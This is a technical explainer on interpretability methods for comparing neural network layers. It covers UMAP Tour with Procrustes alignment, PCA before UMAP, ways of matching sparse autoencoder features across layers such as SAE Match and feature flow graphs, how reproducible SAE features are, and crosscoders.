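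AlignedUMAP was misleading for "post". It showed distinct clusters in the first four layers, even though the vectors there were all very similar and many points had their true nearest neighbours in another cluster. The linguist attributed this to AlignedUMAP picking up minor differences between the vectors. The movement penalty may also have carried clusters back from later layers, as can happen in Dynamic t-SNE. Refitting the maps with a penalty weight of zero would help distinguish the two explanations, because if the early clusters remained, the penalty could not be their only cause.

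## Combining nonlinear reduction with linear alignment

AlignedUMAP and similar methods align two-dimensional maps while fitting them. The analyst can instead use UMAP only to reduce each layer to a moderate number of dimensions, then use linear methods for the alignment and the final view. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* suggested such a hybrid pipeline in its conclusion. The article mostly argued for linear views, but it acknowledged that nonlinear methods have more freedom in placing points and generally make better use of a few dimensions. Wide layers were also a problem for its own method. A nonlinear first step could make a wide layer small enough to tour, and the user could still steer the final projection by hand.

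Li and Scheidegger, two of that article's three authors, built a pipeline of this kind the following year and called it UMAP Tour.

### UMAP Tour step by step

1. Run a set of images through the network and record every layer's activations. In convolutional layers, average over neighbouring positions to reduce the number of columns.
2. Fit UMAP to each layer separately, with 15 output dimensions and all other settings at their defaults.
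3. To move from a layer with embedding Y to a layer with embedding X, find the orthogonal Procrustes rotation Q that brings X closest to Y.
4. Slide every point along a straight line from its old position to its new one. At time s, between 0 and 1, the positions are (1 − s)Y + sXQ.
5. Show all of this through the Grand Tour, which projects the 15 dimensions to two.

When an animation reused the old axes, a layer that flipped signs caused a collapse. The rotation in step 3 prevents this. If X is Y with every sign flipped, Q flips the signs back and no point moves.

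Li and Scheidegger rotate the embeddings rather than the activations to save computation. The running time of Procrustes grows with the cube of the number of columns. One of the GoogLeNet layers they studied has 40,768 activations per image, so aligning 15 embedding columns instead reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 20 billion. Procrustes also works for any two layers, including layers of different networks, whereas the earlier alignment through the weights required a linear layer between them.

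The user steers the view by dragging groups of points. Axis handles would help little here because a UMAP dimension has no meaning of its own, unlike a softmax neuron, which represents a class such as "sandal".

### How many dimensions to keep

The Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, illustrates why one might keep more than two or three dimensions. In three dimensions it has to pass through itself, so points from distant parts of the surface end up in the same place. When Li and Scheidegger used UMAP to embed one in three dimensions, the algorithm's repulsion pushed those points apart and tore the surface. In four dimensions the surface doesn't have to cross itself, and UMAP kept it whole.

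The four-dimensional version is harder to look at because any single three-dimensional view of it shows a crossing that doesn't exist in four dimensions. Li and Scheidegger therefore combine the embedding with a tour. As the view rotates, points that only seemed to coincide move apart.

The Klein bottle is a toy example, though Li and Scheidegger cite earlier work that found a similar structure in small patches of natural images. They also note that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as the surface it represents. That minimum can be too low a target, since a Klein bottle is a two-dimensional surface but its embedding needs four dimensions.

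For real activations, they measured how UMAP's loss changed with the number of dimensions. In the 40,768-dimensional GoogLeNet layer, the loss fell a lot between two and four dimensions and a little more up to eight, then levelled off. In the softmax layer, which has 1,000 neurons, the loss was still falling at 19 dimensions, the most they tried. They chose 15 as a compromise between preserving structure and keeping the animation smooth. That seems to be more than the larger layer needs, and it may be too few for the softmax layer.

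A flat loss curve is only a rough guide to how many dimensions the embedding needs. Li and Scheidegger don't discuss what the loss leaves out, but UMAP's neighbour weights discard most information about density and absolute distance before the fitting begins, so adding output dimensions can't recover it. The analyst could also count how many of each image's nearest neighbours in the activations remain its neighbours in the embedding, and stop adding dimensions when that count stops rising.

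The right number of dimensions may also depend on the number of inputs, so a setting that works for 1,000 inputs may not work for a million. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that the number of dimensions needed to preserve the neighbourhoods of a typical graph with n points grows at least in proportion to log n. A trained network's activations probably have far more structure than such a graph, so this doesn't show that 15 dimensions are too few for 50,000 images.

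Extra dimensions may also help the alignment, for a reason that Li and Scheidegger don't give. Two-dimensional maps can arrange the same four clusters in ways that no rotation or reflection can align. In 15 dimensions, 16 cluster centres can all be equally far apart, and a rotation or reflection can then turn any such arrangement into any other. But UMAP doesn't have to place clusters at equal distances, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so extra dimensions only reduce the problem.

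### Agreement with CKA

Li and Scheidegger tested the pipeline on four convolutional networks of different depths, trained on CIFAR-10. For the pairs of layers in each network, they computed linear CKA on the original activations and the Procrustes score on the 15-dimensional embeddings. The two measures had correlations of 0.949, 0.938, 0.895 and 0.962, and the grids of scores showed similar blocks.

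This is good evidence that UMAP preserved the broad pattern of which layers resemble each other. The evidence is weaker than the correlations make it look if, as is common, both scores are high for neighbouring layers and fall with distance, because that shared trend alone would produce a strong correlation. Comparing the scores among pairs of layers that are equally far apart would remove the trend.

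The test is also a poor check on individual images. Suppose 100 out of 50,000 images jump to the opposite side of an otherwise unchanged embedding. If those images are at a typical distance from the centre, the Procrustes score between the old and new embeddings falls only from 1 to about 0.996. UMAP could therefore misplace a hundred images at every layer without visibly changing the grid of scores. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it matters because the paper's most interesting observations are about small groups of images.

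### Dogs and fish with people

In GoogLeNet's first convolutional layer, UMAP Tour arranged ImageNet pictures mainly by colour. By layer 12, the pictures formed groups for the direction dogs were facing, for animal faces, and for human faces, although few training labels concern people.

Li and Scheidegger then tracked pictures that contain both a person and an animal. At layer 12, pictures of dogs with people were in a cluster of humans. By layer 17, they had moved to the main cluster of dogs. Pictures of people holding fish did not move between those layers and joined the other fish only after layer 19, close to the output. Li and Scheidegger conclude that GoogLeNet takes the presence of people into account when it classifies other objects.

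The pictures' final positions are unsurprising, since the network has to give both kinds of picture an animal label. The new claim is the difference in timing, which depends on the paths. UMAP positioned the images separately at each layer, so a small group with nearly balanced links to two large clusters could change sides after a slight change in those links. The analyst can check the timing without a map by finding the ten nearest neighbours of every dog-with-human picture in the pooled activations at each layer and counting how many show dogs without people. If the count rises steadily between layers 12 and 17, and the equivalent count for fish stays low until layer 19, the claim about timing is right.

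UMAP Tour can also place two networks side by side. Layer 18 of ResNet-50 and layer 15 of GoogLeNet had a similarity score of 0.81, and their aligned views matched for dogs, food, vehicles, and bugs and snakes. But GoogLeNet had a cluster of electronics, buildings and clothing, which were more spread out in ResNet-50. A single score could not have shown where the layers differed. The cluster still needs the same kind of check as the dogs.

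### What the rotation can't repair

The last step of UMAP Tour is linear, so a gap on the screen reflects a gap in the 15-dimensional embedding. It may not reflect a gap in the layer's activations, because the first step is UMAP, which makes each image's 15 coordinates depend on the whole dataset.

Procrustes alignment can't correct the distances that UMAP distorts. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts its alignments to rotations and reflections because they preserve every distance and angle within a representation. That is a good reason to use them on activations, but when they are applied to two UMAP embeddings, they preserve the distorted distances too.

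Suppose a layer copies its input exactly, but UMAP happens to place two groups at −2 and 2 in the first embedding and at −4 and 4 in the second. No rotation makes these match, so the animation shows both groups moving outwards by 2 units. The viewer would naturally conclude that the layer had separated the groups. Allowing Procrustes to rescale the embedding would fix this example, but not one in which some groups moved apart and others moved together.

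Viewers can also misread the frames between two layers, because a frame halfway through a transition is an average of two embeddings and doesn't represent any layer. *dtour* includes a similar method, which fits a two-dimensional map for each frame, starts each fit from the previous map, and aligns the results with Procrustes. Its interface marks the in-between frames with a visual cue, because they only help the viewer keep track of points.

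The distance remaining between an image's two positions after alignment, or residual, is a useful warning. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* calculates this kind of residual for each input to find inputs on which models disagree. In UMAP Tour, the residual combines changes between layers with differences between the two UMAP fits. An analyst can estimate the second part by fitting UMAP to the same layer twice with different random seeds and aligning the results. Movement between layers is worth interpreting only if it is clearly larger than the movement between those two fits.

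### Aligning before reducing

Li and Scheidegger reduced the activations first because aligning tens of thousands of columns takes a lot of computation. A language model's residual stream often has only a few thousand dimensions, and a Procrustes alignment of 4,096 columns is feasible. The analyst can then rotate the activations before reducing them, so that UMAP's distortions don't affect the alignment.

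*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) aligns hidden states directly in this way. It fits a rotation from each layer to a target layer on a sample of the training data, then applies it to separate validation data. The aim is to remove changes of viewpoint and leave the nonlinear steps the model takes towards a conclusion. However, a rotation doesn't remove a stretch along one axis, which is also linear, so the remaining change isn't purely nonlinear.

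### PCA before t-SNE or UMAP

The opposite order, with PCA first and then a two-dimensional t-SNE or UMAP map, is much more common. Training slides from SIB, a Swiss bioinformatics institute, give the usual reasons: PCA reduces noise, removes redundant columns and makes UMAP faster. The speed gain can be small, because PCA also takes time and t-SNE needs to compute the distances between inputs only once, as jlmelville points out in notes on the t-SNE package smallvis.

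If PCA keeps every component, it only rotates the data, so the distances and the neighbour weights don't change. Any loss comes from the components the analyst drops. *Preserving clusters and correlations* (2025) notes that distances become distorted when the remaining components don't cover the variation in the data. Dropping components can only shrink distances, so inputs that differ mainly along a dropped component become neighbours.

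A common rule is to keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance. In the earlier example of sentences about cats and cars, this would keep only the neuron unrelated to the topic, on which each cat sentence has the same value as a car sentence. UMAP would then preserve neighbour relationships that have nothing to do with the topic.

Language models can produce the same problem on a larger scale. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) applied PCA to the layers of five models. In the middle layers of the four transformers, the first two components held 98% to 99.8% of the variance, so the 95% rule would leave UMAP with at most two dimensions. In the middle layers of Mamba, which is not a transformer, two components held only 10% to 20%, so the same rule would keep many more. Massive activations probably cause the concentration in the transformers. Excluding the affected tokens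 before PCA would test this.

Keeping a fixed number of components is safer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reduced LLaMa's 4,096 dimensions to 512 before running UMAP and reported that this hardly affected the results. It also left out the first token of each text and used cosine distance, so that a few very long vectors could not dominate the map. UMAP placed the outputs of attention and MLP layers in separate regions. PCA plots showed the same separation, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of UMAP.

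The best number of components depends on what the map is for. *DR-SNE* (2026), which introduces a variant of t-SNE, tested several numbers and found that the maps preserved neighbourhoods best with 10 to 20 components and overall distances better with more. Such a test should compare the map's neighbours with those in the full activations. A map can reproduce the neighbours in a ten-component reduction very well even if PCA has already replaced many of the original ones.

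PCA can also help check the nonlinear map made from its output. *dtour* shows a UMAP map of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains next to a tour of the first eight principal components. One choroid plexus cell type formed a single cluster throughout the tour but split into two distant clusters in the UMAP map. Blood cells formed an island in the map without any comparable gap in the tour. *dtour* attributes such splits and gaps to the nonlinear step. That is probably right for many of these cases, but the tour only steps through successive pairs of components. Two groups can overlap in every pair and still be separate along a mixture of all eight, so distances measured across all the components given to UMAP would be better evidence.

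### The case for each kind of reduction

Li and Scheidegger defend UMAP on practical grounds. PCA may need many components to cover the variance of a very wide layer, but a browser can animate only a limited number of dimensions smoothly. PCA leaves out the components beyond that limit, whereas UMAP tries to fit the neighbourhoods of the whole layer into the available dimensions. Lakshika's *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* gives a small example of the same advantage. A single t-SNE map showed three clusters that took several linear projections to see, but placed them very close together although they were far apart in the data.

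The earlier argument for linear views was that a change on the screen should match the change in the data. UMAP Tour loses this match in its first step because UMAP is nonlinear. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* had already assigned linear methods to questions about geometry, such as which classes a network confuses, and nonlinear methods to questions about grouping. UMAP Tour is suited to the latter. If UMAP places an image with equal probabilities for two classes inside one of their clusters, no later projection will move it back between them.

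### Hybrids that match whole layers

The most thoroughly tested recent hybrid places layers, not inputs, on the map. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, wanted to find out where a language model changes when further training improves its reasoning. They compared six base models with reasoning-trained versions of the same models:

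1. Record activations at 11 points inside each layer and compute CKA between all pairs of points in the model.
2. Keep the highest 10% of scores in each row and turn them into a diffusion map. This nonlinear method imagines a walker who steps between points according to their similarity, and gives similar coordinates to points from which the walker tends to go to the same places.
3. Use Procrustes to rotate the first three coordinates of the reasoning-trained model onto those of the base model.
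4. Average the first coordinate within each layer and measure how far the layer has moved.

The largest movements were in a continuous run of layers that made up 15% to 35% of each model. To test whether these layers mattered, Lee and colleagues copied the layers' weights from the reasoning-trained model into a third version, trained to follow instructions. Without further training, average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on 87 maths problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder competitions. In all 18 combinations of model and test, copying the chosen layers worked better than the average result from copying equally long runs elsewhere.

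They also did better in all 18 than runs chosen directly from changes in the CKA scores, without the diffusion map or the rotation, so those extra steps seem to have helped. But the method was sensitive to its inputs. When Lee and colleagues chose the layers using problems from the two harder competitions, the chosen run beat the average of three random runs in only three of six models for one competition and one of six for the other. For the Llama model, they also raised the selection threshold because the usual one picked out 15 of its 32 layers.

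*Latent Functional Maps* (2024) uses a related design to match two representations of the same kind of data. It builds a nearest-neighbour graph for each representation and finds the patterns that vary most smoothly over each graph, which are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. It then fits a linear map from one set of patterns to the other. This map transfers values attached to inputs, such as class membership, not the inputs' positions. The graphs contain only neighbour relations, so any structure they miss is lost before the linear map is fitted, as in UMAP Tour. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, presents the method as one of fourteen that rely on knowing which items in two representations correspond.

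## Matching separately learned features between layers

The features of two separately trained SAEs are in unrelated orders. To match them, an analyst computes a similarity for every pair of features, one from each SAE, and then uses a rule to choose matches from these similarities. The same procedure works for ordinary neurons, as long as the similarity compares their activations.

### Choosing a similarity

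One way to match features between two layers is to run text through the model and correlate the activations of each pair of features over all tokens. This works even if the layers have different widths or axes, but it requires a lot of text because most features are rarely active. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used 10 million tokens to compare neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 86% of the feature pairs were active together on ten tokens or fewer, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

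The cosine similarity between decoder directions can be computed from the SAEs' weights alone, without any text, but the two layers must share axes, as layers of the residual stream do. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, could not use it with the published attention SAEs for Gemma 2 because those SAEs take inputs with 2,048 dimensions, while the residual stream has 2,304. They trained their own attention SAEs.

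The squared error between decoder directions is closely related. For two directions f and g of length 1,

‖f − g‖² = 2 − 2 cos(f, g),

so both measures rank the candidates in the same order. They can differ only if the vectors have different lengths.

Comparing two features by when they are active can give the opposite result from comparing them by their decoder directions. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* for SAEs that reconstruct activations perfectly. For example, one feature might be active for "bank" in financial news and another for "bank" in travel writing, while both add the same direction to the reconstruction. Their decoder similarity is then 1, although they are never active together. Two features can also always be active together, in fixed proportion, and add directions at right angles.

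Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares how removing each feature changes the model's output. If the rest of the model were linear, causal similarity would equal the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two features' directions after the rest of the model had transformed them. Two features that are never active together would then have a causal similarity of 0, however similar their directions.

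Balcells and colleagues tried matching features by decoder cosine early on, but dropped it because the results were not promising. Laptev and colleagues, however, found that it predicted well which features were active together in Gemma 2.

### Choosing a matching rule

Suppose features A1 and A2 at one layer have these similarities to features B1 and B2 at the next:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
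| A2 | 0.85 | 0.1 |

Four common rules give four different answers:

| Rule | Matches | Total similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | A1–B1, A2–B1 | 1.75 |
| Mutual best match | A1–B1 | 0.9 |
| Greedy one-to-one | A1–B1, A2–B2 | 1.0 |
| Optimal one-to-one | A1–B2, A2–B1 | 1.65 |

Best match pairs each feature with its most similar target, even if another feature already has that target. Mutual best match keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's best match, so A2 and B2 stay unmatched. The greedy rule, which *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes for comparing two models, repeatedly takes the most similar pair among the features that are still unmatched. After it pairs A1 with B1, only A2 and B2 remain, so it pairs them despite their similarity of 0.1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the optimal assignment, which is the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

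The optimal assignment does not pair A1 with B1, the most similar pair in the matrix, because doing so would leave A2 with a very poor partner. A feature's partner therefore depends on every other feature in the two dictionaries. Removing A2 would change A1's partner from B2 to B1, even though A1 itself would be the same.

The choice of rule may matter less in real dictionaries than in this example. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts. Best match and the optimal assignment produced nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (intersection size divided by union size). The rules may differ more between layers. When Laptev and colleagues used matches to predict layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B from layer 14, best match by cosine explained more variance than any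 one-to-one assignment they tried.

### When features split, merge, appear or vanish

If both dictionaries have the same size, a one-to-one assignment gives every feature a partner, whether or not it has a real counterpart. Suppose layer 10 has a "dog" feature, while layer 11 has separate "poodle" and "terrier" features. "Dog" can pair with only one of them, and the other has to pair with something unrelated. A feature that vanishes after layer 10 also gets paired with a leftover feature at layer 11.

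Discarding pairs below a similarity threshold can hide the split of one feature into several. In an idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, a feature's activations divide between new features that are never active together. The original feature's activation similarity to each new feature is the square root of the new feature's share of the original's energy (mean squared activation). With shares of 70% and 30%, the similarities are about 0.84 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 would keep only the match with the larger new feature, so the split would look like one feature that had become a little narrower.

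They propose using optimal transport to allow fractional matches. Each feature gets a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy. A transport plan distributes the weights of one dictionary over the features of the other so that each receives exactly its own weight. Moving weight between dissimilar features incurs a larger penalty, and the plan keeps the total penalty low. In the idealised split, the plan would send 70% of the original feature's weight to one new feature and 30% to the other.

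In a small language model, two SAEs trained on the same layer each had a feature for words such as "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. Fractional matching doesn't identify vanished features by itself, because all of a feature's weight must be assigned to some partner, so the analyst has to check whether it went only to dissimilar ones. The fractions also depend on the text and on a penalty that spreads the weight more evenly.

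Balcells and colleagues used two simpler one-way measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is. If a "dog" feature at layer 10 is active for every mention of a dog, it has high necessity and low sufficiency for a "poodle" feature at a later layer.

They used these measures to look for features that combine like logic gates. An "Estonia" feature at layer 2 had a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer 1 features, one for places in the Baltic region and one for names associated with Estonia. They describe this as resembling an AND gate, but necessity only shows that both earlier features are active whenever the Estonia feature is. In an AND gate, the Estonia feature would also be active whenever both earlier ones are, which the analyst would have to check separately.

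They also counted how many features continue from one layer to the next, requiring a correlation of at least 0.95. A "panic" feature continued from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the features at each layer had no such counterpart, and this share rose to about 80% in later layers.

A feature with no counterpart in the next layer's SAE may still be present in the model, because the SAE may have failed to represent it. Balcells and colleagues therefore looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. They found no sign of them there and suggest that the features may have split or merged. They searched only along each feature's original direction, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

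### SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues developed SAE Match, which compares SAE weights by squared error and finds the optimal one-to-one assignment. They tested it mainly on Gemma 2 2B, using published SAEs in which a feature's activation is zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold θ. Before matching, they fold each threshold into the weights:

e′ᵢ = eᵢ/θᵢ,  b′ᵢ = bᵢ/θᵢ,  f′ᵢ = θᵢfᵢ,  θ′ᵢ = 1,

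where eᵢ is feature i's encoder direction, bᵢ its encoder bias and fᵢ its decoder direction. This doesn't change the SAE's output. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and a value of 3 before thresholding. It is active and adds 3f to the reconstruction. After folding, the value is 1.5, the threshold is 1 and the decoder vector is 2f, so the feature still adds 1.5 × 2f = 3f.

If we match only the decoders, the method looks for the pairing π that minimises

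Σᵢ ‖f′ᵢ − g′π(i)‖²,

where g′ are the folded decoder vectors at the other layer. The full method adds similar terms for the encoders and biases.

Folding affects the pairing less than it might seem to. A one-to-one pairing uses every vector exactly once, so the sum of their squared lengths is the same for every pairing. Minimising the squared error is therefore the same as maximising

Σᵢ θᵢφπ(i) cos(fᵢ, gπ(i)),

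where φ are the thresholds at the other layer. Folding gives more weight to features with high thresholds. If all the features within each layer had the same threshold, it wouldn't change the pairing at all, even if one layer's thresholds were ten times the other's.

Balagansky and colleagues found that folding improved the matches, as judged by a language model. Laptev and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later found that folding had almost no effect on the pairing in most versions of the method. It did help when they used the matches to predict the next layer's activations, where scale matters.

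Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by asking GPT-4o mini whether the text descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. It labeled almost no matches "same" before layer 10, but the number rose after that. The researchers mainly attribute the low number in early layers to differences in sparsity between the SAEs there. The average number of active features per token jumps from 59 at layer 3 to 125 at layer 4, and choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the predictions of the next layer. But this average stays between 68 and 73 from layer 5 to layer 9, so sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

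Another possibility is that the descriptions are unreliable. In GPT-2, Balcells and colleagues found two features with a correlation of 0.998, one automatically described as "names followed by a country or position" and the other as "the word 'aur'". The second description was right for both features, but a judge who saw only the descriptions would have rejected this almost perfect match.

Balagansky and colleagues also matched layers 10, 12 and 20 with every later layer. The descriptions gradually became less similar but remained noticeably alike for about five layers.

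Matching only the encoders worked poorly between layers 19 and 20, while matching only the decoders worked about as well as using both. An encoder has to detect its own feature without responding to others that overlap with it, so its direction may depend more on the rest of the dictionary, which would explain the weaker matches. The size of the difference is still surprising, because *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that the encoder and decoder directions in Gemma 2's SAEs are closely aligned.

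In the final test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer. They encoded the activations at one layer, reordered the features according to the matches, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. The model then continued from these predicted activations as if it had run the skipped layer. From layer 10 onward, this did little harm to the model's text predictions. When they varied the sparsity of the SAEs at layers 20 and 21, the predicted activations were most accurate with about 70 active features per token. An SAE with too few active features loses information, while one with more than 100 has more matches that can be wrong.

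In the layer-skipping test, a simpler baseline did at least as well as the matched features. It reconstructed the earlier layer's activations with that layer's own SAE and passed the result on, without matching any features. The test may therefore succeed mainly because one layer changes the residual stream only a little, which would make it weaker evidence for the matches than it seems.

### Feature flow graphs

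SAE Match compares one residual-stream SAE with another, so it can't show where a new feature came from. Laptev and colleagues also train or obtain SAEs for the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they find the best match by decoder cosine in the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output. They interpret the results as follows:

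| Similarity to previous stream | Similarity to attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The residual stream carried the feature forward |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Decoder cosine doesn't explain the feature |

Linking these matches from layer to layer gives a feature flow graph. Laptev and colleagues checked which of a feature's matched predecessors in Gemma 2 2B were active at the same token, and the most common result was that none were.

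They also tested whether predecessors affect the features they match, by removing an active predecessor from the model's activations and checking whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match worked better than removing a random one of the five most similar features, so the similarity ranking helps predict which features have a causal effect. But if a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them. Even that often failed, so the graphs miss some of the causes.

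In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in the MLP output together predict a feature after the layer. To test a triple, they removed the MLP feature at tokens where both earlier features were active. They counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

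Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples had strong effects. In 88.0% of these, neither earlier feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the later one. With a threshold of 0.4, the figure was 62.1%. The Gemma-3-4B test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, and the figure at 0.7 was 53.6%.

High cosine still predicted a strong effect. In Pythia, 70.2% of triples with an MLP cosine of at least 0.7 had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. High cosine is therefore fairly good evidence of a causal link, but looking for it is a poor way to find all such links. A feature can cause another without having the same meaning, so these figures don't show that cosine misses 88% of counterparts. For example, a feature for "Paris" might help to activate one for "France", but no matching rule should pair them.

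### Chains of matches

An analyst can follow a feature over many layers by matching the features in each layer with those in the next and linking the matches. Errors accumulate along the chain. If each match has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of ten matches has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being entirely right.

Real errors are probably not independent. If the same 10% of features caused all the errors at every layer, the chains for the other 90% would be correct through all ten steps. The average accuracy per step therefore doesn't determine how many long chains are correct.

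A chain of matches can also end at an unrelated feature even if every match is correct. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two such steps in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, so the first and last features have a cosine of roughly zero. If the steps turn in unrelated directions, the cosines multiply, giving 0.49 after two steps and 0.03 after ten.

One of Laptev and colleagues' graphs has this problem. It traces a particle physics feature at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B back to the start of the model. The descriptions stay close to particle physics as far back as layer 7. The layer 7 feature's best match in the previous residual stream has a cosine similarity of only 0.3, while a feature in the MLP output has 0.82. The graph still continues to layer 0, where the description is about neglect or care in family relationships. Ending the graph at the weak match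 would be safer, and Laptev and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.5 when they build graphs for some of their steering experiments.

The alternative to chaining matches through the intermediate layers is to match distant layers directly. Balagansky and colleagues compared both approaches and found that chained matches were adequate for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but became worse than direct ones as the distance grew. Direct matching can also fail, because a feature's direction can change gradually across layers while its meaning stays the same. A match is more credible if both approaches produce it.

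### Features that depend on the training run

All these methods assume that the two SAEs will learn the same feature if both layers contain it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs on the same activations, in the same order, from different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared for an MLP in Pythia-160M, and 30% for one in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

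This limits how many features can be matched between layers. Suppose a layer copied its input exactly, and the SAEs before and after it were as variable as the ones for Pythia. By the same criterion, 58% of the features would seem to disappear.

The results for SAE Match may be too favourable for a related reason. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the Gemma 2 SAEs in the published collection started from the same random seed, and they conclude that the positive results probably depend on this. The shared seed could have led SAEs at neighbouring layers to learn more similar features, although it did not keep those features in the same order, since Balagansky and colleagues found large errors when they paired features by number. Repeating the experiment with a different seed for each layer would show how much the shared seed mattered.

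The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on fewer tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, all at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. These are their results for a common type of SAE called BatchTopK:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder matching agree | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
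|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Agreement between the encoder and decoder is weak evidence that two features are the same. In another type of SAE, the encoder and decoder both matched a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code. A pair with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1 had practically the same description for both features.

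Some features are much more reproducible than others. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, counting a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. An SAE trained with the older ReLU and sparsity penalty had far more stable features (81%) and far fewer unstable ones (0.3%), but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

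Unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. Most of the features they matched with the next layer were stable.

An unstable feature may still reflect something real in the model. If several features lie in one plane, different SAEs can describe that plane with different sets of directions, none of which match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs also occupied similar subspaces. However, those subspaces had an effective dimension of around 60% of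 the layer's width, so a match between them is much less informative than a match between individual features.

Clear descriptions don't guarantee that features are reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score well. A language model might therefore label two matched features "same" even though neither would reappear if the SAEs were retrained.

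Before matching two layers, the analyst can train at least two SAEs on each layer and set aside the features that don't reappear across that layer's SAEs. If a feature reappears reliably at layer 10 but has no counterpart in any of the layer 11 SAEs, differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the missing match.

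## Learning features jointly across layers

Matching features after training works only if the two SAEs learned the same features, and separately trained SAEs often don't. An alternative is to train the dictionaries of several layers together, so that training determines which features correspond and the analyst doesn't need a matching rule. But part of that correspondence then comes from the training objective and may not reflect the network.

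### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and rebuilds many layers at once. If a(ℓ) is an input's activation vector at layer ℓ, the crosscoder computes one list of feature activations for all the layers,

f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ E(ℓ)a(ℓ) + b),

and rebuilds each layer from that list with a separate decoder:

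â(ℓ) = D(ℓ)f + b(ℓ).

Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖a(ℓ) − â(ℓ)‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖,

where dᵢ(ℓ) is feature i's decoder vector at layer ℓ. A crosscoder feature therefore has the same activation at every layer, but its direction can change from one layer to the next.

The norm of dᵢ(ℓ) shows how much the crosscoder uses feature i to rebuild layer ℓ. If a feature has norms of 0, 0.8, 1 and 0.1 at four layers, it contributes mainly to the second and third. The norms are comparable across layers because Lindsey and colleagues first rescaled every layer's activations to a common size. The penalty pushes a norm towards zero wherever the feature contributes little.

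The penalty sums the decoder norms across layers, so a feature with norm 1 at four layers receives the same penalty as four single-layer features with the same activation. Using the norm of the four concatenated decoder vectors instead would halve the penalty, since √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while the sum of the norms is 4. Cross-layer transcoders, described below, use this second kind of penalty.

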